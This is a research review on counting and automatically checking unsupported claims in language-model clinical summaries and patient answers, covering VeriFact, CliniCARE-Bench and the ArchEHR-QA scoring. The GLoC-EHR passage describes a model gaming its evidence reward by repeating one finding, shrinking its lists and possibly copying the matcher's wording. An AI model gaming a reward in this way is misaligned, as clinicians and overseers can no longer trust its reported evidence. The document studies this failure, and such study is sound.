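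Clinicians have rarely counted errors in answers that models wrote from clinical notes. Most of the available figures are for summaries. In the largest study, Asgari and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment and minor otherwise. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes such notes.

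The doctors found that 1.47% of the 12,999 note sentences lacked support in the transcript and that 3.45% of the 49,590 transcript sentences contained relevant information missing from the note. The table gives these results in other units.

| Measure | Unsupported or contradicted | Omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Share that were major | 44% | 16.7% |
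| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that unsupported statements are more likely than omissions to cause harm. This is true per error, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major unsupported statements by 286 to 84.

The 1.47% is an average over 18 experiments, most of which tested different prompts. One prompt produced 54 unsupported statements in 25 notes and another produced three. The worst prompt had GPT-4 extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note. Other systems that answer questions in several steps may have the same problem, because an error in an early step can spread to everything after it. The average also seems to include one set of notes written by clinicians, who made slightly more unsupported statements than the model but fewer omissions.

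Studies that start from written records are smaller. In the comparison on simulated primary care records, clinicians found 11 errors in the AI summaries and 12 in the summaries other clinicians wrote. They called only one of the AI's errors a hallucination, the invented reason for the metformin increase. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo on clinicians' notes from 100 emergency visits. The models invented some information and left out relevant details, but on average reviewers rated the errors as having low potential for harm.

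*Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* used Asgari and colleagues' scale in a Japanese hospital and found one omission and 19 unsupported statements. Ten of the 19 (53%) were major, close to Asgari and colleagues' 44%, but the types of error differed. False negations made up 30% of the unsupported sentences in the GPT-4 notes and none of those in the Japanese summaries. Mixing up unrelated topics accounted for 17% in the GPT-4 notes and 63% in the Japanese summaries.

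Published rates of unsupported content in medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to the reporting guideline *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*. Much of this range reflects what the researchers counted. If each sentence has a probability $p$ of being unsupported and errors are independent, the share of texts of $n$ sentences with at least one error is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

GPT-4's notes averaged 29 sentences. With an error rate of 1.47% per sentence, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one error if errors were independent, compared with 7% of five-sentence answers. Studies could therefore report an error rate of 1.47% or 35% for the same text, depending on whether they count sentences or documents. Errors tend to cluster, so the true shares of notes and answers with errors are probably lower.

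Annotators also disagree about what to count as an error. In the study of physicians' calls, the model inferred from a patient's confusion and history of cirrhosis that liver disease was affecting the brain. Nobody on the call had said so, and the raters marked it as a hallucination, although many doctors would draw the same conclusion. Stricter raters report higher error rates for the same text. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions, gave no error rates because its researchers found errors too difficult to label reliably.

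A model can also lower its rate of unsupported statements by writing less. In *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, GPT-4 made four unsupported statements about intensive care patients. ChatGPT and Llama 2 made none, but their summaries were less complete, so they had fewer chances to make such errors.

*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) shows the same trade-off with more data. When models rephrased long notes in one go, 90.4% of the facts they wrote had support, but they kept only 31% of the original facts. When they rephrased the notes in chunks, they kept 79%, and 86.8% of the facts they wrote had support. The number of facts written per note rose from 101 to 297, so the number without support rose from about 10 to about 39. Which method is better for answering a patient's question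 depends on whether a missing fact or a false one would do more harm, and that varies with the question.

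## Checking claims against the record automatically

Clinicians found most of the errors described so far by comparing the text with its source, which is slow. *Artificial Authority*, a 2026 review of language models as judges in healthcare, cites a study in which doctors took about ten minutes to rate one summary of a patient's records, while OpenAI's o3-mini took 22 seconds. A system that answers every message in a clinic's inbox would need a fast, automated check before anyone reads the answer.

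### The checking procedure

Most automatic checkers work in four steps:

1. Software splits the answer into atomic claims, each small enough to be supported or unsupported as a whole.
2. It gathers evidence for each claim, either the sentences that the answer cites or whatever a search of the record finds.
3. A model judges whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.
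4. The system corrects, deletes or flags the claims that fail.

Splitting sentences into separate claims matters because a sentence can be only partly right. A language model usually does the splitting, and the results are good for simple text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from answers on general topics. One claim misstated its source, and 13 couldn't be understood on their own.

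Clinical text is harder to split. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a summary in which several tests, including CT scans and an echocardiogram, showed no sign of three conditions. The model turned this into a claim that the echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart, showed no infection around the eyes. Models also differ in how much they extract, and any claim they leave out goes unchecked. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) compared models on clinical notes and found that Gemini produced relevant and correct facts, while Llama 3 produced fewer and less consistent ones.

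An automatic check can compare a claim with its cited sentences, which tests the citation, or with the whole record, which tests whether the answer is faithful. A system should ideally do both. If the cited sentences don't support a claim but others in the record do, the claim needs a better citation. If nothing in the record supports it, the claim should be removed.

The judging step needs rules for borderline cases. In Liu and colleagues' prompt for checking claims against a clinician's summary, a plausible claim that the summary doesn't mention counts as "not addressed", and the model may not use outside knowledge to judge it. A claim must also match the summary's level of certainty. If the summary lists pneumonia as a possibility, "she had pneumonia" counts as contradicted, and so does a hedged version of something the summary states outright.

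*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that corrects its own answers. It retrieves new passages for each claim, labels the claim true or false, and rewrites the false ones, for up to three rounds. It then rewrites the whole answer to include the corrections. This rewrite comes after the final check, so it could introduce errors that the system would not catch.

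Two measures summarise the result. If an answer makes $n$ claims and the evidence supports $n_s$ of them, claim precision is

$$P_{\text{claim}} = \frac{n_s}{n}$$

An answer could score 1.00 by stating a single safe fact, so claim precision needs a partner. Evidence coverage is the share of the facts that a good answer needs, $F$, that the answer actually reports:

$$R_{\text{finding}} = \frac{|F_{\text{reported}}|}{|F|}$$

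### The bile-duct answer, claim by claim

The sample answer to the bile-duct question has three sentences, which split into about ten claims. The table compares each with the note.

| Claim | Cites | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stones and sludge blocked the bile duct | 1 | supported |
| Medication alone might not clear the blockage | 1 | not addressed |
| Doctors recommended ERCP for that reason | 1 | not addressed |
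| The procedure let doctors see the problem directly | 1, 7, 8 | inferred from what ERCP involves |
| Doctors placed a stent | 1, 7, 8 | supported |
| Doctors later removed stones | 1, 7, 8 | supported |
| Doctors removed sludge | 1, 7, 8 | inferred, since the last X-ray found nothing left |
| The patient received the antibiotic Zosyn | 3 | supported |
| Zosyn was for an infection | 3 | inferred from the pus |
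| Zosyn could not clear the sludge and stones by itself | 3 | not addressed |

Claim precision is 0.40 if only explicit support counts and 0.70 if reasonable inferences count too. Nothing in the note contradicts the answer. The three claims the note doesn't address are medically plausible, but they are the ones that answer the patient's question about medicine. The last claim is unsupported because nobody gave the antibiotic Zosyn to dissolve sludge, so the note isn't evidence that it failed to. A lenient checker might still accept the claim, because sludge blocked the stent three days after doctors advised continuing Zosyn.

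If the four essential sentences are the required facts, evidence coverage is about 0.50. The answer includes the stent and the removal of the stones, but omits the rising liver tests and the blocked stent.

The answer's strict citation F1 of 0.50 does not reflect any of this. Deleting the three unaddressed claims while keeping the citations would raise claim precision from 0.70 to 1.00 and leave F1 at 0.50. Adding citation numbers 5 and 6 to the existing sentences would raise F1 to 0.80 without changing the wording the patient reads.

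It would be better to replace the three claims with a statement that the excerpt doesn't explain why doctors chose ERCP over medication. Deleting the claims would leave no mention of whether medication could have worked.

### Entailment models, AlignScore and language models as judges

An entailment model is a classifier that takes two texts and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. These are the labels needed to check a claim against a patient record, and the model can be small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. But most entailment models are trained on pairs of short, general texts that don't look much like patient records, which are full of abbreviations.

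AlignScore returns a number instead of a label. It cuts the source into chunks $c_i$, scores every answer sentence $s_j$ against every chunk, keeps the best score for each sentence and averages them:

$$A = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_i \, a(c_i, s_j)$$

The average can hide a serious error. Three sentences that score 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10 average 0.67, the same as three sentences that each score 0.67. The score also can't combine evidence from two distant parts of a record, because it uses only the best chunk.

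The result also depends heavily on the source text. AlignScore checks claims against the record only when the record is its source text. In the 2025 competition, Soni and colleagues first computed AlignScore against the essential note sentences and the questions, then against the clinicians' answers. DMIS Lab scored 92.4 on the first comparison and 9.2 on the second.

A language model can check a claim against dozens of facts at once, follow written rules such as Liu and colleagues', and produce an explanation that a clinician can read. It costs more to run, and its verdicts depend on the prompt. Most of the recent clinical checkers still use one because many claims about patients require combining several pieces of evidence.

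### VeriFact

VeriFact, developed at Stanford, checks text against all of a patient's other notes. It splits both the text and the notes into short statements. For each statement in the text, it searches the notes by meaning and by keyword, reranks the results, and gives up to 50 of them to Llama 3.1 70B, with the date and type of each source note. The model then labels the statement "Supported" if the record fully supports it, "Not Supported" if the record contradicts it or supports only part of it, or "Not Addressed" if the record doesn't mention it.

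In one example, a summary stated that doctors had intubated a man because his septic shock was getting worse. VeriFact labelled this invented reason Not Supported because, according to the nursing notes, he was intubated for a procedure.

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on two hospital-course summaries for each of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, one written by the patient's clinician and one by Llama. Three clinicians labelled each of the 13,290 statements, which took 1,618 hours in total, and a majority vote set the correct label. The table shows how often VeriFact matched that label on the Llama summaries, using reranked facts from the whole record.

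| Facts retrieved per claim | Atomic claims (%) | Whole sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.9 | 70.4 |
| 10 | 77.3 | 83.5 |
| 25 | 85.3 | 91.6 |
| 50 | 88.8 | 92.1 |

The best result in any configuration was 92.7%, on sentences. The version published in *NEJM AI* in December 2025 reached 93.2%, according to HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026). *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes an updated release of the data that adds verdicts from Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and versions of DeepSeek-R1. These models are all well behind those of December 2026.

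VeriFact is about as good as an individual clinician on sentences and worse on atomic claims when both are compared with the clinicians' majority vote. Chung and colleagues conclude that it exceeds the average clinician, because clinicians agreed with each other at most 88.5% of the time. But that figure compares pairs of clinicians, while VeriFact's compares its labels with the majority vote, which is easier to match. When one of three clinicians dissents, only one pair in three agrees, but two of the three clinicians match the vote. Individual clinicians would therefore have matched the vote on about 94% of atomic claims and 92% of sentences, although these figures are slightly high because each clinician's own vote counts towards the majority.

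A bigger problem is that nearly all of the claims were supported. Chung and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, which corrects raw agreement $p_a$ for the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\mathrm{AC1} = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{3} \pi_k (1-\pi_k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of labels of type $k$. For the atomic claims in Llama's summaries, $p_a$ was 0.885 and AC1 was 0.88. Both values are possible only if clinicians chose "Supported" more than 90% of the time. A program that labelled every claim "Supported" would probably have matched the clinicians at least as often as VeriFact did.

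Overall agreement is a poor guide to whether a checker catches errors. Suppose 5 of 100 claims lack support, and a checker catches four of them but also flags seven supported claims. It agrees with the correct labels 92% of the time, yet most of its flags are false alarms. A checker that never flagged anything would agree 95% of the time. A hospital choosing a checker should ask what share of the unsupported claims it catches and what share of its flags are correct.

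With five facts per claim, VeriFact's labels differed from the clinicians' on 29% of atomic claims. This is far more than the share that lacked support, so most of the differences must have been false alarms where the search had missed the evidence. VeriFact also tends to label claims Not Supported where clinicians label them Not Addressed. On the summaries that clinicians wrote, which include information from ward notes and conversations missing from MIMIC-III, its best agreement on atomic claims was 64.9%, rising to 79.2% when the two negative labels were merged. A hospital with an incomplete record can expect many true statements to be flagged.

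The clinicians also found these labels hard. Pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time on atomic claims in Llama's summaries that at least one clinician had labelled Not Supported. A two-to-one split produces almost exactly this rate, 33%, because only one of the three pairs agrees, so all three clinicians seldom agreed that a claim was unsupported. This uncertainty about the correct label makes misses difficult to measure.

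Other checkers narrow the task. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) also compares each statement in a summary with MIMIC-III records, but uses only two labels, supported and not supported. This avoids the distinction that VeriFact handles badly, but it gives a contradicted dose the same label as a missing detail. *DOSSIER* (2024), an earlier system from Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, turns a claim into a database query over the structured record. It suits claims about laboratory values or drug orders, and it doesn't send any patient's record to a language model.

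### CliniCARE-Bench

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied claim checking to agents that search a record themselves. It tested 16 systems on 750 audit questions about MIMIC-IV patients, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system had to answer yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous" in a report with citations. Three leading models set the reference verdicts, and clinicians agreed with 64 of a sample of 70.

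The benchmark measures citations at two levels. Record-identifier precision is the share of cited patient, admission and note numbers that appear in the evidence the system retrieved. Claim precision is stricter because the cited evidence must support the claim and concern the right patient, admission and time. GPT-5.5 splits each report into claims and judges them.

Coverage also has two levels. Retrieval coverage counts the required parts of the record that the system searched, and finding coverage counts the required findings that its report addresses. The table shows six of the systems.

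| System | Correct verdicts (%) | Identifier precision (%) | Claim precision (%) | Finding coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 96.4 | 76.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 | 98.5 | 88.4 | 84.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6 | 99.3 | 92.5 | 78.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7 | 99.9 | 90.3 | 60.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3 | 99.4 | 93.0 | 73.2 |

Systems now almost never invent identifiers, so checking that the cited note exists catches very little. The 16 systems still make unsupported claims, at rates of about 3% to 13%. For every claim the evidence contradicted, three to five others could not be verified. Some of the unverifiable claims may be true, since a claim without a usable citation also counts as a failure.

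Systems with well-supported claims did not reliably reach correct verdicts. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the fewest correct verdicts of all 16 systems but higher claim precision than Claude Opus 5. Across all 16, the rank correlation between claim precision and correct verdicts was −0.28. A report can cite every statement properly and still apply the wrong rule or miss the finding that matters. Claude Opus 5 had the best finding coverage, so part of its lower precision may come from reporting more.

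The five OpenAI systems had the five highest claim-precision scores, but the only judge was also an OpenAI model. Chatrath and colleagues attribute the lead to Codex, the software that ran those models, and point out that GPT-5.5 ranked only fourth among the five. That ranking doesn't rule out the possibility that the judge favours the reporting style of OpenAI models in general. Only OpenAI's models ran on Codex, so the results can't separate the two explanations. Grading the same reports twice changed claim precision by at most 0.02, which shows that the judge is consistent but doesn't test whether its grades are correct.

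### Rewarding supported evidence in training

A checker can also provide a training signal. Shin and Kim (2026), in *GLoC-EHR*, trained a small model to predict death in hospital, a long stay or readmission, and to list its evidence first. The model reads coded events such as diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results instead of notes. Part of its reward depends on whether each listed finding matches an event in the patient's record. For $m$ findings, the evidence score is

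$$S = \frac{1}{\max(m, 4)} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \xi_i$$

A supported finding scores $\xi_i = 1 - f$, where $f$ is the share of training records that contain the event, so a routine blood test scores low. Unsupported and repeated findings score zero. These details were added after the model exploited the reward in earlier runs. When every supported finding counted, the model got a high reward by repeating one. When the sum was divided by $m$ alone, its lists shrank from 11 findings to fewer than six.

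After this training, the share of listed findings that matched nothing in the record fell from 58% to 44%. Training without the evidence terms left it at 57.7%. Predictions were about equally accurate with or without those terms. With them, the average list shortened from 10.1 findings to 7.8, so the model dropped about two or three unsupported findings per answer and added very few supported ones.

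The matcher accepts a finding if all the content words of either the finding or the event's description appear in the other, or if the two share enough words and the description contains every distinctive word of the finding. It can therefore distinguish "acute on chronic renal failure" from "acute on chronic heart failure", although most of the words are the same. The finding and the description must also have the same direction (such as "low"), negation and attribution to family history.

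The matcher doesn't match "kidney failure" to "renal failure", so some of the remaining 44% are probably correct paraphrases. It also accepts "sodium" as a match for a low sodium result, although the word alone gives no information about the patient. Because the same matcher provided both the reward and the test, the model may have improved partly by copying the wording of the event descriptions. The matcher also doesn't check the reasoning that follows the list, where an invented cause would appear.

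The model didn't depend on the better-supported evidence. Shin and Kim hid the cited events from the part of the model that stores individual events, and compared this with hiding other events. The predicted outcome changed in 0.9% of cases when the cited events were hidden and in 1.1% when other events were hidden. The model still had a summary of the whole record, which could have made up for the hidden events.

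### Claims that are hard to check

A checker can test a claim of absence, such as Llama 4's in the tuberculosis case, only against the whole record. *VERGE* (2026) extracts symptoms of early-onset colorectal cancer from notes. Before it accepts that a symptom is absent, it searches the full note for the symptom and its synonyms, then checks whether any mention shows that this patient has it now, so that "denies rectal bleeding" doesn't count as bleeding.

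Even if a complete search of the record finds no mention of something, that doesn't prove it was absent. One CliniCARE-Bench patient had cirrhosis, fluid in the abdomen and confusion caused by the liver disease. Doctors would normally test such fluid for infection, but the record contains no test. The right verdict was "lack of data", yet 13 of the 16 systems gave a definite answer, and seven of them stated that infection had been excluded.

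If a claim needs two sentences from different notes, a checker that retrieves only one will wrongly flag the claim as unsupported. When Chung and colleagues restricted VeriFact's search to the current admission, agreement on atomic claims fell from 88.8% to 83.6%, even though Llama had written the summaries from that admission alone. Older notes may have helped by describing the patient's history more clearly. But they can also contain errors that doctors have since corrected, and VeriFact treats every note as true.

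Medical inference is harder still, because it isn't obvious how strict the check should be. Liu and colleagues' rule against outside knowledge would reject "Zosyn was for an infection" in the bile-duct answer, though any doctor would accept it. A looser rule lets invented causes through. In one of VeriFact's published examples, the claim is that a man became confused because he took the sleeping drug Ambien instead of his methadone. The model labelled the claim Supported and cited a nursing note that he had taken the wrong drug. That note doesn't give a cause for the confusion, and in another note in the same evidence, a doctor called the confusion "likely related to infection".

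*VERGE* tests separately whether the text mentions the finding and whether the conclusion is clinically valid. A positive claim must pass both tests.

A checker may miss the kinds of errors that the writing model tends to make, especially if the same model does both jobs. In the VeriFact study, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged them. A model that wrongly attributes an intubation to septic shock when writing may repeat the error when checking. VeriFact caught that error, but its overall agreement doesn't show how many similar ones it accepted. The relevant test is how often a checker catches errors from the model whose output it will check, since planted errors and errors from other models may be easier to find.

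Running the same model again is unlikely to solve this. When Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times on 148 cases, each system gave the same wrong verdict all three times on 13.5% to 20.9% of the cases. Agreement between models from different companies was more informative. In a sample of the reference verdicts, the clinicians agreed with all 46 that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had reached unanimously, but with only 18 of the 24 that the models had decided two to one. The clinicians had read the models' reports first, which probably raised both figures. Still, the difference suggests that a claim should go to a person when unrelated models disagree about it.

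## How well automatic scores match human judgement

The checkers described above judge one answer at a time, while the ArchEHR-QA leaderboards rank whole systems by citation F1 and several measures of how closely their answers resemble a reference text. These scores are easy to compute, but they are useful only if higher-scoring systems also write answers that people consider better. Soni and colleagues had no time to test this before publishing the 2025 results, and planned a manual assessment. The follow-up, *Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026), is the largest comparison of automatic scores with human ratings for this task.

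### The six text-similarity scores

| Score | What it compares |
|---|---|
| BLEU | The share of the answer's short word sequences that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for very short answers |
| ROUGE | The words that the two texts share; the benchmark's version, ROUGE-Lsum, counts words that appear in the same order in both |
| SARI | The words the answer adds, keeps and drops relative to a source text, and whether the reference does the same |
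| BERTScore | The meanings of the words in the two texts, through their embeddings |
| AlignScore | How well the reference supports the answer, as estimated by a trained model |
| MEDCON | The medical concepts that the two texts mention |

BLEU and ROUGE depend on exact wording. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference sentence is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same as the reference.

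BERTScore was their solution. For recall, it matches each of the $m$ reference words $r_i$ with the most similar answer word $a_j$, using the cosine between their embeddings, and averages the results:

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j} \cos(r_i, a_j)$$

Precision is the same calculation starting from the answer's words, and the final score is the F1 of precision and recall. Even unrelated sentences get fairly high cosines, so an optional rescaling sets the average score for random sentence pairs to zero. ArchEHR-QA values are mostly between 30 and 47 out of 100, so the organisers probably use the rescaled version.

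MEDCON comes from *Aci-bench* (2023), a dataset for writing notes from consultations. It looks up words from the two texts being compared in a large medical vocabulary and computes an F1 over the two sets of concepts. It doesn't record whether a text affirms or denies a concept. It uses only some groups of concepts, including drugs, devices, disorders and anatomy, but not procedures. If ArchEHR-QA kept that definition, its MEDCON score counts the stent in the bile-duct case but not the ERCP.

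A false answer can score higher than a true one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the reference is "Doctors started antibiotics because the X-ray showed pneumonia." An answer that changes the ending to "showed no pneumonia" keeps all eight words of the reference, so its single-word ROUGE is 0.94 and its MEDCON is perfect. The answer "She got the drugs for a lung infection" is true but shares only the word "the" with the reference, so its ROUGE is 0.13.

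BERTScore handles paraphrases much better but still has trouble with rearranged sentences. Zhang and colleagues tested it on pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". Given a true paraphrase and a false one, BERTScore ranked the true one higher about 69% of the time, compared with 53% for BLEU and 50% for guessing. This weakness matters for clinical answers because the most serious error in Llama 4's pneumonia answer was reversing a cause and its effect.

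### How the benchmark combined the scores

In 2025, the organisers averaged the six similarity scores $s_k$ into a "Relevance" score and then averaged that with strict micro F1 for citations:

$$\text{Overall} = \frac{1}{2}\left(F_1 + \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} s_k\right)$$

The 2026 ranking of written answers used the mean of the six similarity scores alone. Arvan and colleagues warn that this mean combines very different measures that may partly conflict. (They count nine measures, but their published scores fit a mean of six.)

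In a plain mean, the measures that vary most between systems have the most influence on the ranking. In the final 2025 results, leaving out one extreme team, AlignScore spanned 25 points, MEDCON 17, BERTScore 12, and the other three measures six to seven each. LAMAR scored higher than FK on five of the six measures, but FK's AlignScore was 11 points higher, so FK took first place for Relevance by 35.9 to 35.0.

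Shields-Menard and colleagues report that the 2025 scoring script cut each answer to 75 words before comparing the text, so facts after that point didn't count towards the score. Irankhah and Fodeh couldn't run MEDCON on their own computers because access to the official scoring environment was restricted, so they developed their system without this metric, which made up one sixth of the score used for ranking.

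### The study of 2,800 answers

Soni and Demner-Fushman collected answers to the 100 test cases of 2025 from 28 systems, comprising the 24 described competition entries and four of their own baselines, which used Llama 4 and Mixtral. Three medical students, drawn from a pool of 26, independently rated each answer. A physician reviewed each student's first five ratings and corrected obvious mistakes, but did not change ratings that reflected real differences of opinion.

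The students answered three questions about each answer:

- **Does it answer the question?** The choices were yes, partially and no.
- **Does it use evidence from the note?** "Yes" meant that at least one statement had support in the note, "no" that none used the note, and "refutes" that the note contradicted at least one statement.
- **Does it use general medical knowledge?** "Yes" meant knowledge that fitted the question, "no" meant none, and "conflicting" meant knowledge that was wrong or contradictory, including hallucinations.

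For each question, the table shows each label's share of the 8,400 judgements. It also shows the share of answers that received each label when the researchers combined the three judgements in two ways.

| Question | Label | All judgements (%) | Majority vote (%) | Reliability model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | yes | 45.5 | 45.9 | 45.6 |
| | partially | 31.4 | 27.4 | 27.1 |
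| | no | 23.1 | 20.7 | 27.3 |
| Uses the evidence | yes | 82.6 | 88.3 | 72.8 |
| | no | 10.0 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| | refutes | 7.3 | 3.6 | 14.0 |
| Uses general knowledge | yes | 27.3 | 20.8 | 33.9 |
| | no | 68.9 | 74.5 | 58.1 |
| | conflicting | 3.8 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

More than half of the answers did not fully answer the question, while far fewer contradicted the note. According to Soni and Demner-Fushman, the lowest-rated answers mostly rephrased the evidence without addressing the patient's question.

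A single supported statement was enough for an answer to count as using evidence, so the 82.6% for this measure could include answers made up mostly of unsupported statements. The study estimates how often answers contradicted the note, but not how often they contained an unsupported claim.

The published examples show how much the ratings can miss. The table compares three rated answers to the question about the 88-year-old woman's antibiotics with the Llama 4 answer discussed earlier, which Soni and Demner-Fushman reviewed themselves. The essential sentences for this question are 5 and 6.

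| Main point of the answer | Cites | Strict F1 | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no information about whether she needed antibiotics | 1 | 0 | worst at answering the question |
| The antibiotics were a precaution after her head injury | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 0.33 | worst on evidence and on knowledge |
| She had pneumonia, which could have led to complications without treatment | 5, 6 | 1.00 | best on all three questions |
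| She had pneumonia, and an X-ray showed low oxygen | 5, 6 | 1.00 | answers the question, but the note refutes one statement |

Citation F1 separates the two bad answers from the two good ones, but it can't distinguish an answer the students rated highly from one with a refuted statement. The best-rated answer says the pneumonia worried the healthcare team because of possible complications, and cites sentence 5, which mentions neither the worry nor the complications. The students' form allowed this as general knowledge, but under a strict definition of grounding the claim is unsupported.

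### How far the raters agreed

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement in the same way as Gwet's AC1, the measure from the VeriFact study, but it estimates chance agreement differently. It uses the agreement expected if the raters had assigned the same mix of labels at random.

| Question | Pairs of raters who agreed (%) | Expected by chance (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 58.1 | 35.9 | 0.347 |
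| Uses the evidence | 76.5 | 69.8 | 0.222 |
| Uses general knowledge | 62.2 | 55.1 | 0.159 |

These values are low. Much of the disagreement on the first question was between "yes" and "partially", and kappa rose to 0.545 when the researchers merged the two. Merging labels made almost no difference for the other two questions.

Soni and Demner-Fushman point out that kappa can be misleadingly low when one label dominates, as "yes" does for evidence. AC1, an agreement measure less affected by this imbalance, would be about 0.72 for the same ratings. But a high figure would mostly reflect agreement that an answer used the note at all, which is easier to judge than whether there is a contradiction.

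The published counts allow a rough estimate of how often students agreed on contradictions. Students chose "refutes" 615 times, but at least two of the three chose it for only 101 answers. Together with the rates of full and partial agreement, these counts imply that when one student found a contradiction, another student rating the same answer agreed 16% to 40% of the time. At least one student found a contradiction for 440 to 514 answers, or 16% to 18%.

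The refuted share therefore depends heavily on how the votes are combined. A majority vote discards every contradiction that only one student noticed, which leaves 3.6% of answers labelled as refuted. The other method, MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), estimates how reliable each rater is, infers the most probable label, and labels 393 answers (14.0%) as refuted. Since only 101 answers had two or more votes for "refutes", at least 292 of the 393 must depend on a single student's vote.

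MACE can choose one rater's label over the label chosen by two others because it assumes that each rater either knows the right label or guesses according to personal habit. Suppose each of three students knows the label half the time and otherwise guesses "yes" 90% of the time, "no" 7% and "refutes" 3%. Two vote "yes" and one votes "refutes". Because the students often guess "yes" but rarely guess "refutes", the single "refutes" vote is stronger evidence than the two "yes" votes. If all three labels are equally likely beforehand, as the standard version of MACE assumes, there is an 86% chance that "refutes" is the right label. If "refutes" has only a 5% chance beforehand, that figure drops to about 31%.

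Both methods are defensible. Contradictions are easy to overlook, so one careful reader may well notice one that two hurried readers miss, but a student can also misread the note. Nobody settled the disagreements afterwards, so the study supports only a range, roughly 4% to 14%, for the share of answers that contradict the note. That range would narrow considerably if practising clinicians reviewed the few hundred answers with a single "refutes" vote.

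### Rank correlations

Soni and Demner-Fushman ranked the 28 systems by each automatic score and by the students' ratings, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. For every pair of systems, two rankings either agree on which is better (a concordant pair) or disagree (a discordant pair). With $C$ concordant pairs and $D$ discordant ones among $n$ systems,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

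Identical rankings have a tau of 1, unrelated ones about 0 and opposite ones −1. Each range in the table covers two human rankings, one made by adding up the students' labels as points and one made with MACE. The last column converts tau into the share of the 378 pairs of systems that the automatic and human rankings put in the same order.

| Human rating | Automatic score and its reference | Tau | Pairs in the same order |
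|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | BERTScore, clinician's answer | 0.52 to 0.56 | 76–78% |
| | ROUGE-1, clinician's answer | 0.41 to 0.44 | 71–72% |
| | AlignScore, clinician's answer | 0.34 to 0.39 | 67–70% |
| | SARI, note text | −0.43 to −0.40 | 29–30% |
| Uses the evidence | SARI, note text | 0.55 to 0.66 | 78–83% |
| | BLEU, note text | 0.31 to 0.44 | 66–72% |
| | Citation F1 | 0.33 to 0.39 | 67–70% |
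| | Citation precision | 0.11 to 0.16 | 56–58% |
| Uses general knowledge | BERTScore, clinician's answer | 0.48 to 0.55 | 74–78% |
| | SARI, note text | −0.45 to −0.18 | 28–41% |

The study's abstract describes the automatic rankings as closely matching the human ones. This is generous, since even BERTScore put more than a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order. The result is still useful because once a clinician has written one reference answer per case, researchers can score any number of new systems without more human work.

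With only 28 systems, a tau below about 0.26 could easily arise by chance. The correlation for citation precision is therefore not clearly different from zero, and the order of the stronger scores could change in another sample. AlignScore, which had the most influence on the 2025 Relevance ranking, matched the students' ratings less closely than BERTScore did.

Of the automatic scores, SARI against the note correlates best with the students' ratings for using evidence, but has one of the lowest correlations with their ratings for answering the question. Systems that stay close to the note's wording are evidently rated well for using evidence but often fail to answer the question. A single overall score hides this conflict, as would a single human rating.

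SARI matched human judgement of whether answers use evidence better than citation F1 did. Soni and Demner-Fushman attribute this to how the systems work. Nearly all of them choose their evidence in a separate step before writing, so citation F1 mostly measures how good that step is, not whether the written text uses the chosen sentences. SARI does reflect this, because it makes a comparison with the text.

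That explanation is plausible, but the rating form probably also contributed. The students checked only whether at least one statement had support, and an answer that copies a few phrases from the note will almost always pass. To score well on citation F1, however, a system has to cite most of the essential sentences. If the students had checked every statement and looked for missing facts, citation F1 might have done better and SARI worse. The study also used the macro average of citation F1, while the competition ranked by the micro average.

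The correlations for the knowledge rating don't measure medical accuracy alone. An answer earned one point for adding acceptable general knowledge, zero for adding none and minus one for getting it wrong. A system that kept strictly to the note, as many of the prompts require, would rank below one that added harmless remarks.

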